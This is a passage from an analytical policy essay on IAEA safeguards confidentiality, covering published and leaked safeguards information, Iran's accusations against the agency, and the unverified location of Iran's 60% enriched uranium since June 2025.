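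Such a split would protect the withheld paragraph only if fewer people received it, because recent experience suggests that anything on GovAtom reaches the press. Board members could read the most sensitive pages in a room at the IAEA's headquarters without taking copies away, much as inspectors read design information at a plant. But experts in national capitals, who often understand the technical details better than the ambassadors, could not then study those pages.

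Some facts are safe to publish because they do not help an attacker. In November 2026, the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the passage from the confidential report. The disclosure alerts other governments to a serious gap in safeguards without helping anyone find the building.

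Publishing also has benefits. Once extracts are in the press, readers need the full text to check them, as does a state that thinks the extracts misrepresent it. Governments that use the IAEA's findings to justify sanctions or force should have to point to something outsiders can examine.

### The annual report

Outside Iran, critics more often complain that the IAEA publishes too little. Each year it writes a Safeguards Implementation Report on its work in all states with safeguards agreements. The Board already reads the full report but publishes only part of it. The parts of the 2019 report that the IAEA did not propose to release include an appendix of data on individual states.

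Even the restricted version has become less informative about how well inspectors do their work, according to FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. It compares the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015. In 2000 the IAEA reported separately on two goals for each type of facility:

- The *quantity* goal is to do enough checking over an accounting period, usually a year, to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity.
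- The *timeliness* goal is to check often enough between inventories to notice a sudden diversion.

Of 276 facilities with material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% and partly met it at another 7%. They fully met the timeliness goal at 85%. The report also analysed why they missed goals, without naming the plants or countries.

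By 2010 the IAEA had combined the results for the two goals into one figure for each type of facility and dropped the separate results for weapon-usable material. The 2015 report gave no results on either goal. It still gave the number of inspections and the days spent on them, but readers could not tell whether the inspectors had done enough to support the agency's conclusions.

FDD accepts that some of the change came from a new approach to safeguards that relies less on fixed criteria for every plant and more on assessing the state as a whole. It argues that the IAEA should publish results anyway, because its guidelines still set minimum goals. This seems right. Member states could judge from the old figures how reliable the safeguards were, and the figures did not disclose where any material was, so confidentiality is a poor reason for withholding such figures.

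Results for small groups of facilities, like national totals of material, need some care. The 2000 report covered 182 power reactors but only four reprocessing plants, and inspectors fully met the quantity goal at three of the four. A reader who knew that one of these plants had been in dispute with the IAEA could probably guess which was the exception. The agency could combine small groups or publish their results several years late, when knowledge of a weakness in inspections at one plant would be less useful to anyone planning to exploit it.

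## Leaks, thefts and accusations of spying

Safeguards information has also got out without the approval of the IAEA or its Board. A breach of confidentiality occurs when someone obtains such information without authority, even if no harm follows. A state can publish its own declaration by mistake, a hacker can break into a server, and an inspector can pass on what he learned at work. A government can collect the IAEA's internal papers, or the agency can secretly give one state's information to another. The best-documented breach was a clerical mistake in Washington. The most serious accusation is Iran's claim that the IAEA secretly gives Iranian information to Israel, but there is very little public evidence for it.

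### The American declaration of 2009

On 7 May 2009 the US Government Printing Office posted on its website a 266-page draft of the first declaration that the United States had prepared under its Additional Protocol. The draft listed hundreds of civilian nuclear facilities and activities. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, traced the mistake step by step in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009).

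The draft gave the building and vault numbers of the highly enriched uranium store at Y-12 in Tennessee, with a diagram of that part of the building. Another 13 diagrams showed a plutonium oxide store in South Carolina, several power reactors and fuel plants, and other facilities. Under the IAEA's draft guide on sensitive information, this level of detail would be secret, although the pages on commercial plants did not give the quantities and types of nuclear material there.

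The agencies that supplied the information had handled it carefully. The Department of Energy marked its pages "Official Use Only", and Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials hand-delivered theirs to the Department of Commerce on a disc. Commerce merged the information using IAEA software, which automatically stamped the pages "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". This is the IAEA's highest classification, but it has no legal force in the United States, and nobody added an American marking to the merged document. The State Department then told the White House that the contents were "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that some later readers had never dealt with.

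In the House of Representatives, the Parliamentarian read the one-page covering message but not the declaration, and concluded that an unclassified document could be printed. A clerk had doubts, so she locked the draft in a safe and consulted three other offices and an IAEA official in New York, who told her, correctly, that each state decides how to treat its own declaration. The next day she ordered the printing, and the printers scanned the pages without reading them.

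The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that follows government secrecy, found the document on 1 June and posted its own copy. The Printing Office took its version down and recalled the paper copies, but the text was still on several websites in October.

The IAEA did not leak anything, because it received the final declaration only in July. But officials compiled the list only because the Additional Protocol required it. They told GAO that most of the information was already public but became sensitive when collected in one document. Preparing a safeguards declaration can therefore create a risk before the IAEA receives it.

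Officials from the Departments of Energy and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the release did not appear to have damaged national security. None of their agencies formally assessed the damage. The officials argued that this was unnecessary because they had already checked the draft for anything of direct national security significance. The Department of Energy asked its laboratories to review their security, but no site increased it. The only concern from a commercial plant came from Turkey Point in Florida and was about its spent fuel pool, but satellite images already showed the building that housed the pool.

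The Federation of American Scientists, in its post *GAO*, was surprised that the auditors still called the document sensitive when its publication had done no harm. This is a fair objection to keeping the list of sites secret, but a weaker one to keeping the vault number secret. Energy secretary Steven Chu told a House hearing that he was concerned about the Y-12 store, according to eWeek's *U.S. Nuclear Information Leaked on GPO Web site*. Attacks on nuclear stores are so rare that a few months without one prove little about whether a drawing would help an attacker.

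There is no public evidence that the three protesters who broke into Y-12 in 2012 used the draft, which had appeared online three years earlier, and the site has been well known since the Second World War. Someone could still blame the leak because it came first. Accusations about Iran often rely on the same kind of sequence, with far fewer facts available to check whether one event led to the other.

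### The server that the IAEA had switched off

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo (Persian for "swallow") posted contact details for more than 100 experts who worked for the IAEA. The agency acknowledged the theft two days later, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). An IAEA spokesperson quoted in DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) said the information came from "an old server that was shut down some time ago". Parastoo wanted the experts to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme, and threatened to publish each expert's whereabouts.

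Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, did not recognise anyone on the list. He looked them up and reported on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2012), that they seemed to work with the IAEA's Atomic and Molecular Data Unit, which has nothing to do with inspections. If he was right, the intruders had embarrassed the agency but had not obtained any state's declaration.

Parastoo then claimed to have confidential information and access to a newer server, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Lewis's check of the first list could not rule out these claims. But the group had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and contact details for people outside the safeguards department are weak evidence that it could access safeguards files.

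The confirmed part of the theft is still relevant to safeguards because the server was old. Switching off a server does not protect data already copied from it, and the IAEA also has old safeguards files to protect. The threat was also directed at people. An expert whose address is online may have to move house, which is harder than changing a lock at a plant after a leak. No attack on any of the listed experts is publicly known.

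### Complaints about former officials

Iran's main complaint about insiders concerns former IAEA officials. In a February 2021 letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran said it had repeatedly reported confidentiality violations by former officials, most recently in December 2020. Iran named one of them, Olli Heinonen, a former Deputy Director General for Safeguards. It wanted a prompt investigation of its complaints against him, including whether former officials could still open the GovAtom website.

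The letter does not identify anything that Heinonen disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge the complaint. Former staff remain bound to secrecy, but not about facts already made public, and many of the detailed reports on Iran are public. A former official who discusses those reports on television breaks no rule, even if his expertise makes him a more damaging critic than other commentators.

To support its case, Iran would have to quote a statement that revealed a fact not public at the time, which the speaker could have known only from his work in Vienna. Quoting it in an open letter would confirm the fact to everyone. Iran could have given examples privately in its earlier complaints, but then only the IAEA could say whether they were convincing. The question about GovAtom is easier to answer because the agency can check its list of accounts without discussing any secrets.

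### The IAEA's papers in Iranian hands

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), dated 31 May, reviewed Iran's past nuclear work at the Board's request. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), the agency wrote that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that the incident dated back several years and was "clearly incompatible with the spirit of cooperation".

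Iran denied the accusation. In a reply that the IAEA circulated on 3 June, Iran called the passage slander, complained that the agency had presented no proof, and said the matter would stay on its agenda until the agency withdrew the accusation.

The accusation deserves some weight because the IAEA has more to lose from being wrong than an anonymous hacker does, and "conclusive" is a strong word for an agency that usually writes cautiously. But neither Grossi, in his reported remarks, nor Iran, in its reply, explained which documents were involved or how Iran allegedly obtained them.

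If Iranian agents copied papers that inspectors had brought to Iran, the remedy is for inspectors to carry fewer papers. If they got into the files in Vienna, other intelligence services could presumably do the same, and every state's declarations were at risk. That would support Iran's old complaint that the IAEA cannot protect secrets, although Iran itself would have been responsible for the breach.

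The likely harm in either case is to inspections. Thieves gain little from an analyst's notes on what a state has failed to explain, but the state can use them to prepare its answers. If inspectors plan to ask the owner of the hypothetical store why a ventilation duct is new, a government that has read the question a month in advance has time to install a paint booth that would explain the duct.

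### Iran's claim that the IAEA helped Israel

In the same week, Iran said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* reports that the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, said Iran had obtained thousands of pages through "infiltration" and "access to the sources", but gave no details. Grossi said the material seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects. His comment made a theft more plausible, but did not show that the papers came from the agency.

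Iranian sources then told the semi-official Fars News Agency that the documents proved "complete coordination between the IAEA and Israel", and that the IAEA had secretly given Israel classified communications from Iran. Iran released some of the documents to support these claims. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, they were mostly the academic correspondence of Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's former envoy to the agency. One concerned a 2020 university panel at which she was uncomfortable about sitting beside an academic who would discuss Israel's nuclear programme.

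The Jerusalem Post describes other papers in the release as public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, and as letters and emails arranging routine consultations between him and the envoy. It concludes that nothing in them shows Grossi abandoning his neutrality. Both newspapers are Israeli and have a stake in the matter, but their descriptions are specific, and anyone with the released papers can check them.

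To prove the accusation, a document would have to show that someone at the IAEA sent Israel information that Iran had given the agency in confidence and that Israel could not already read legitimately. Israel is a member of the IAEA with its own mission in Vienna, so its diplomats can presumably read the Director General's reports on Iran on GovAtom the day he issues them. Neither newspaper describes a document that meets these conditions. The unreleased pages might meet them, but Iran had a strong incentive to publish its best evidence first.

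States also pass information to the IAEA. Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and gave documents from it to the agency, which says it checked them independently before asking Iran about them. Iran's reply of June 2025 complained at length that the agency relied on Israeli material. Accepting a tip does not breach confidentiality, but the conversation that follows could. If an analyst asks the informant for a clearer photograph of the north end of a building, the informant learns that inspectors have not been able to explain that end.

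Iran has since repeated the accusation without new documents. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Grossi had "become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to Iran's other enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports no evidence for this and no immediate response from the IAEA.

In December 2025 Iran Daily carried a more careful version of the argument, one that does not require a spy. It said that whatever inspectors learned in wartime would go from the IAEA to the Board, then to governments, and so to the enemy. Each of those steps is ordinary and mostly lawful. How much damage the information could do depends on how much detail from the inspectors' notes reaches the Board report.

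### What would have to be true

In Iran's broadest statement about the consequences, its Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the Board in September 2026 that past breaches had disclosed sensitive information, which was then "exploited to facilitate acts of sabotage against safeguarded nuclear facilities". The mission named no plant, document or date in that passage.

For a leak from the IAEA to have helped a particular attack, five things would have to be true:

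1. The IAEA held the information before the attack.
2. Somebody without authority obtained it from the agency or from a government that had received it.
3. It reached the attackers while they could still use it.
4. It told them something new, or made them noticeably surer of something they suspected.
5. They acted on it.

The Fordow pages that inspectors wrongly took to Vienna a month before the war clearly meet the first condition, but there is no public evidence that they meet the second. The American draft certainly meets the second condition, though no known attack followed from it.

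The fourth condition is usually the hardest to establish because attackers have other sources.

| What an attacker wants to know | Would the IAEA have it? | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Where a large plant is | Yes | Published addresses, satellite images |
| The layout of an underground hall | Yes, in the design information | Informants, builders, stolen national files |
| Which room holds the uranium today | As of the last report or visit | Informants, surveillance of vehicles |
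| A scientist's home and daily route | Declarations have no item for it | Informants, phone data, surveillance |
| What survived a strike underground | Only after inspectors return | Informants, intercepted messages |

The claim is weakest for killings. An assassin needs to know where somebody lives and when he drives to work, and states declare neither to the IAEA. Inspectors learn the names of some staff, but staff names also appear in scientific papers and sanctions lists. In its reply of June 2025, Iran accuses Israel of assassinating nuclear scientists, but it does so to argue that Israeli intelligence is unreliable, not that the IAEA helped to find the victims.

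Attacks on big plants are also poor evidence of a leak, because an attacker can find a nuclear power station without secret files. Iran counted 17 waves of strikes on its safeguarded sites in 2025 and 2026, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*, and said one hit a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Israel probably also learned more about some past activities from the archive it seized, half a ton of documents by its prime minister's account, than the IAEA knew at the time.

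Iran also told the IAEA that saboteurs had probably caused the uranium contamination that inspectors found at Turquzabad and Varamin. It maintains that it had nothing to declare at Varamin and that Turquzabad was an ordinary area of warehouses and scrap yards. If so, the saboteurs could not have found either place through leaked declarations.

The IAEA's information would be most valuable to an attacker after a strike. Satellites can photograph the holes in a mountain but not the halls underneath, so the attacker may not know whether the bombs destroyed the centrifuges or the uranium. An inspector who walked through the tunnels would know, and the attacker could use a detailed report to the Board to choose its next targets. This is the strongest argument for Iran's worry, though it concerns future inspections more than past leaks.

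A vague claim is also more likely to be true than a specific one. Suppose each of the five conditions has a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that a leak helped one particular attack is then 1 in 32, or about 3%. Across 17 independent attacks, the chance that a leak helped at least one of them would be:

1 − (31/32)¹⁷ ≈ 42%

The percentages are invented, and strikes in one war are not independent because the planners share the same intelligence. On these assumptions, the real figure would be between 3% and 42%. A leak may have helped an attacker at some point, but investigators cannot check a claim that covers every breach and every act of sabotage. Iran would make a stronger case by naming one incident.

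Press TV's *IAEA report in May 2025 became pretext for US-Israeli attacks against Iran* (2026) reports a different complaint, from former IAEA inspector Yousry Abushady. He says the agency's May 2025 report gave Israel and the United States a pretext to attack by reviving allegations the agency had already resolved. Israel did attack 13 days after the date of the report. But this complaint is about the agency's conclusions and doesn't depend on any leak, so better encryption at the IAEA would not address it.

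### Why the accusations are hard to settle

GAO could reconstruct the American mistake because it had access to the document, could trace it from office to office and could interview most of the people involved. The White House, however, did not let the auditors interview its staff and sent lawyers to answer instead. No comparable auditor has publicly examined any of the disputes between Iran and the IAEA.

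Each side would have to disclose sensitive information to prove its case. Iran might have to reveal the secret itself and how its counter-intelligence service noticed the leak. The IAEA's access records might expose weaknesses in its systems or the names of people who work on Iran. Those records would cover only the agency's computers, so even if they showed no breach, they could not rule out a diplomat who photographed a page or an informant inside the plant.

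The attackers know how they chose their targets, but they have good reason not to say. If Israel had an informant at an Iranian plant, Israel would benefit if Iran suspected the IAEA instead. Iranian security officials who had failed to catch the informant would also have a motive to blame the agency. Both governments could therefore have reasons to let the accusation stand even if it were false, although this does not show that it is.

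Companies and spy agencies trace leaks by putting a harmless false detail in one copy of a document and waiting to see who acts on it. A state cannot safely do this in a safeguards declaration, because a false room number would make the declaration incorrect, and inspectors would want to know why.

An accusation can damage cooperation without convincing many people. Consider a government deciding whether to declare a new location for its uranium. Let C be the cost of refusing, such as a dispute with the Board, and L the loss if the declaration leads to a bombing that would not otherwise have happened. Leaving aside its legal duty, the government does better by refusing if:

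chance that declaring leads to a bombing > C / L

Suppose that a bombing would do 50 times as much harm as a dispute, and that any leak from the IAEA would lead to an attack. An official who saw a 2% chance of a leak would then be indifferent between declaring information and withholding it. The accusation that Grossi is a spy can therefore change a minister's advice even if the minister doesn't believe it, as long as it raises his estimate of that chance from 1% to 3%.

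The IAEA's accusation against Iran has a similar effect on the inspectors. Inspectors who suspect that Iran is reading the agency's papers will bring fewer notes, share less with their Iranian counterparts and check those counterparts' answers more carefully. Iran may then take this caution as further proof of hostility.

These accusations only partly explain the breakdown since June 2025, when Iran suspended cooperation by law after the attacks. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Even a perfect investigation of every alleged leak would not end those threats, but it would remove one of the reasons Iran gives for not disclosing where its uranium is.

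## Moving nuclear material to protect it: Iran since June 2025

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it would protect its nuclear material, but it has not said publicly how it did so. Inspectors have not seen the uranium since. A government that expects air strikes has good reason to hide such material from the attackers, and at first this would look much the same as hiding it from inspectors.

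### Two days in June

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. On the same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, in central Iran. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. According to Reuters, the agency planned the inspection for 13 June, the day the bombing began, and had to cancel it.

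The attack therefore explains why inspectors did not learn the plant's exact location that week, but not why they still did not know it 17 months later, since Iran could have given it in a short letter.

Iran had also declared the plant late. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA says Iran had no right to do this on its own. Under the older rule, the information was normally due 180 days before nuclear material arrived. If Iran had followed modified Code 3.1, the IAEA would probably have known where the plant was well before the war.

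In a letter on 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day. According to the IAEA, he wrote that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility to another location in the country, and offered to work with Iran on the matter. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, adds in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that Iran promised to explain the measures in due time, citing national security.

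Under the ordinary reporting rule, Iran could have moved the uranium on 13 June and kept the transfer secret until 30 July, when the inventory change report would have been due, more than five weeks after the fighting stopped. But the bombing also triggered a separate duty to send a special report "without delay" about a possible loss of material.

There is no public proof that Iran moved any of the uranium after the letter. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnel complex at Isfahan. The agency's February report lists four declared facilities whose uranium had been stored in those tunnels, so keeping it there was not in itself a breach. The "special measures" might have meant closing the tunnels, moving the uranium elsewhere, or both.

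### The uranium that nobody has counted

At 25 kg of uranium-235 per significant quantity, the 60% stock amounts to:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This figure is slightly too high if some of the uranium is below 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. That 8 kg contains less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so the uncertainty in the June 2025 figure is small compared with the uncertainty about what has happened since.

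Iran's 184.1 kg of uranium enriched up to 20% would add at most about 1.5 significant quantities. The 60% stock gets most of the attention because it needs much less further enrichment to reach 90%, the level usually called weapons-grade.

The stock is small enough to move easily. Rauf estimates that the 60% uranium would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. If there were exactly 16, each would hold about 28 kg of uranium, and any two together would contain more than one significant quantity.

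The IAEA told Iran on 30 July 2025 that verification of this uranium was overdue under the agency's one-month detection goal. By 13 November 2026, 17 monthly deadlines had passed. The uranium is in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA estimates takes one to three weeks to turn into metal bomb parts if the workshops are ready. The strikes destroyed facilities for making uranium metal, according to Rauf, so Iran might have needed much longer. But without inspections, the agency cannot say whether Iran has built a replacement.

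The IAEA has also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits showing that nobody has tampered with the material since the last count. To restore it, inspectors would have to find every cylinder, identify it and measure its contents.

Inspectors would start from the agency's records from late May and early June 2025, which include an accurate count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. If all the cylinders reappear with the right tags and contents, inspectors can rule out most kinds of diversion despite the long gap. Accounting for the uranium will be harder if bombs broke some cylinders open. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so part of a cylinder's contents could now be dust spread through a collapsed tunnel. Iran might then be unable to account for that uranium, or it could falsely claim that uranium it had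 removed was lost this way.

### The suspension law and the Cairo agreement

Iran's parliament adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 25 June 2025, the day after the attacks ended, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The law lets the Supreme National Security Council resume cooperation once it determines that certain conditions have been met. Rauf cites reports that Iran wanted three guarantees before restoring full cooperation. Only one, that nobody would attack its facilities again, concerned protecting nuclear material. The others were that Iran could continue enriching uranium and that UN sanctions would not return.

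Grossi told the Board on 8 September that a national law may create obligations inside a country but not for the agency (IAEA, 2025). Iran denied that it had abandoned its agreement and said the law only let the council decide on requests for cooperation case by case. But this arrangement put a domestic body in charge of duties that Iran had already accepted by treaty.

Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo the next day. The text is not public, because the agency treats it as a document for implementing safeguards, but Grossi outlined it in a statement on 10 September (IAEA, 2025). The agreement set out procedures for notifications and inspections at all of Iran's facilities, and provided for a report on the attacked plants and the nuclear material there. Iran would follow its new internal procedures, which would make inspections possible. Experts from both sides would review the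 safeguards approach for each facility without changing either side's legal rights or duties.

The Cairo agreement shows that the IAEA was willing to adapt its methods to a country that had just been bombed. Its weakness was timing. The IAEA says Iran agreed to send the report on the damaged plants "at the earliest possible time", which set no enforceable deadline. The Associated Press reported that Araghchi also warned that Iran would consider the agreement terminated after "any hostile act", including the return of UN sanctions. France, Germany and Britain had already begun the process of restoring the sanctions, which returned on 28 September.

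Even so, inspections continued on a limited scale. In November, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, Grossi welcomed access to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in early construction that contained no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the damaged facilities, and Iran had not sent the promised report.

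Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed the resolution asking for the locations of Iran's uranium. Iranian officials had already called the agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Even if Iran's objection to giving the locations was reasonable, cancelling procedures for every facility in the country went much further, and looks more like retaliation than an attempt to protect the uranium.

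### From the second attack to December 2026

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA tried to separate reporting from access by asking Iran to describe the damaged facilities first, so that the two sides could then discuss how to verify the description. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

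The agency also proposed on 18 February that it start by examining the design information for the new Isfahan plant, either at the site or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. An inspector could have studied the drawings in Tehran without entering a tunnel. The agency still wanted to visit the plant afterwards, immediately if possible, because Iran had said that it had been "subjected to" attack and nobody had confirmed this.

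Ten days later, the United States and Israel attacked again. Grossi had attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators on 26 February, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. The IAEA again stopped its inspections in Iran. By early June it had since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to its report that month.

On 10 June the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The Board made the referral on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls council action unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the referral. In October Grossi told the council that access was "Iran's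 legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

When the agency reported on 13 November 2026, it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnel complex, though a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies satellite images, also places it there. The institute describes the complex as heavily damaged, whereas Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, said the complex appeared to have escaped destruction. Both could be right if the bombs closed the entrances but left the tunnels intact.

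A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes their statement that, according to Grossi, there was "no current technical reason" preventing inspectors from reaching the damaged plants. The dispute was still unresolved on 7 December, when PressTV reported that Iran's nuclear chief had said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran, that the Leader had not authorized talks, and that Iran would rebuild the damaged installations with its own expertise (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

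### Iran's reasons

Iran's fear of another attack is well founded. The February attack came two days after a round of negotiations. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), says the United States also violated a memorandum signed in Islamabad in June 2026 and resumed its attacks within weeks. Even an Iranian official who doubts the unproven claim that the IAEA passes information to Israel could worry that a declared store of uranium might be attacked.

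The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about the reward in a letter to the IAEA, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), which called the offer "recent" in mid-November. Iran asked that nobody disclose, misuse or exploit information about its programme. The offer suggests that the United States lacks some of the information it wants, so a precise location could still be valuable to an attacker. However, the money would tempt Iranian guards and drivers as well as IAEA staff, and the guards and drivers would know about a move first.

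Iran also objects to Grossi's public remarks. *IMNA's Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*, an Iranian news agency article, quotes him as saying that the 60% uranium was "under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". The article and the interview it quotes are undated. Iran's mission in Vienna called his remarks an unauthorised disclosure that broke both the safeguards agreement and the IAEA's Statute. The quoted words do not identify a site, so they would help an attacker very little.

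Grossi's March 2026 remark about Isfahan is more specific. The Board published the report naming the tunnels on 4 March, so the remark added only Grossi's judgement that a significant amount of uranium was still there. Iran's objection resembles its 2021 complaint about published reports. It is reasonable on this point because Grossi could have told the Board in private.

Najafi also makes a legal argument, citing two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend an obligation if performing it has become impossible or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. He says Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but cannot perform them. He adds that the IAEA stopped inspections first, when it withdrew its staff for safety reasons.

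This may excuse Iran from taking inspectors into a tunnel full of unexploded bombs, but not from writing a report, in which it could state what it knows, what it cannot reach and how uncertain its figures are. The agreement has no rules for wartime, but it requires special reports after unusual incidents, so it provides for the possibility that something goes badly wrong at a nuclear plant. The IAEA's withdrawal does not excuse Iran from reporting either, since Iran agreed to the halt in June 2025 and inspectors were back at Bushehr by the end of August.

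According to Najafi, a finding of non-compliance also requires credible evidence of a breach, and the agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram". The lack of such a report is relevant, but the Board can refer a state to the Security Council without proof of diversion. The agency cannot produce the proof Najafi demands because it cannot find the uranium.

### The resolutions against attacks

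Iran has international support for its view that the attacks were unlawful. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states take part, adopted resolutions GC(XXIX)/RES/444 in 1985 and GC(XXXIV)/RES/533 in 1990. They provide that "any armed attack on and threat against nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's Statute. Grossi recalled both resolutions in his statement to the Board on the first day of the war, and said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

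The resolutions cover threats as well as attacks, so they support Iran's complaint about statements by the American president. They give a government that declares its uranium a legal argument against bombing it, but they provide no way to stop an attacker and do not release the attacked country from its safeguards obligations.

The phrase "devoted to peaceful purposes" also creates a problem for a state that hides a plant, because the IAEA cannot confirm that a plant is peaceful if it doesn't know where the plant is. Attackers will say that an unverified plant does not qualify for protection, while the owner will say that declaring it would only help them hit it. Inspections did not prevent the attacks on Natanz and Fordow, which inspectors had been visiting for years before the bombing.

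### Hiding from attackers or from inspectors

Protective secrecy keeps information from an attacker while giving inspectors another way to do their work, whereas concealment keeps the information from inspectors. Some behaviour fits one better than the other.

| What to look at | If the state is hiding from attackers | If it is hiding from inspectors | Iran up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged plants at known addresses | Open when it is safe | Open if they reveal nothing | Almost all visited by February 2026, then only Bushehr |
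| A confidential account of the material | Given, perhaps late | Put off indefinitely | None |
| Places the attackers already know | Less secrecy | As much secrecy as before | Isfahan tunnels still closed |
| Substitutes for a normal visit | Some proposed or accepted | All delayed or refused | Wants a wartime protocol; no design check in Tehran |
| The cylinders, once inspectors find them | Tags and contents match the records | Some missing or refilled | Unknown |

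Access to Bushehr proves little about Iran's motives. Iran reported attacks on the site in March and April 2026, yet inspectors worked there in June and September, so the war did not make every inspection impossible. But the power station's location is public, and its reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to only about 4.5%, so Iran could open it without revealing anything about the 60% uranium.

Iran's silence about the new Isfahan plant is harder to explain as protection. If the plant was attacked, as Iran says, the attackers already knew roughly where it was. They may not know which tunnel it occupies or whether the machines survived, so Iran still has something to protect. But showing an inspector the drawings in Tehran would not have revealed whether anything survived.

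Even a statement of quantity alone could help an attacker. If Iran reported that it had recovered all 440.9 kg, the United States would learn that its bombs had not destroyed any. This gives Iran a reason to keep the report from the Board and the press, but a much weaker reason to tell the inspectors nothing.

Past behaviour also affects how suspicious inspectors should be. According to Rauf, inspectors assessed that Iran may have moved undeclared material and equipment, possibly including full cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, to an unknown location in late 2003 and early 2004. They found Iran's explanations technically not credible. But shortly before the 2025 attacks, the agency found no credible indications of a continuing, undeclared and structured weapons programme.

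Iran may also be withholding the information to bargain with it. Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. A bargaining motive would explain why Iran linked its cooperation to sanctions and enrichment, and why it ended the Cairo agreement on the day of a Board resolution. If Iran is bargaining, it may have diverted no uranium, but it has little reason to reduce the uncertainty about its uranium without getting something in return, because that uncertainty makes its offer of verification valuable.

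The public evidence fits a mixture of fear and bargaining at least as well as it fits diversion, but it does not rule out diversion and becomes less reassuring with time. The need to protect the material easily justifies a few weeks of silence after an attack, but fear of bombing alone no longer explains 17 months without even a confidential estimate.

### Declaring later, or to fewer people

The IAEA has left some room for compromise. In August 2025 it offered to adapt its safeguards approaches to Iran's security concerns, and in November 2026 it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". It did not specify a method either time. Three methods could be combined.

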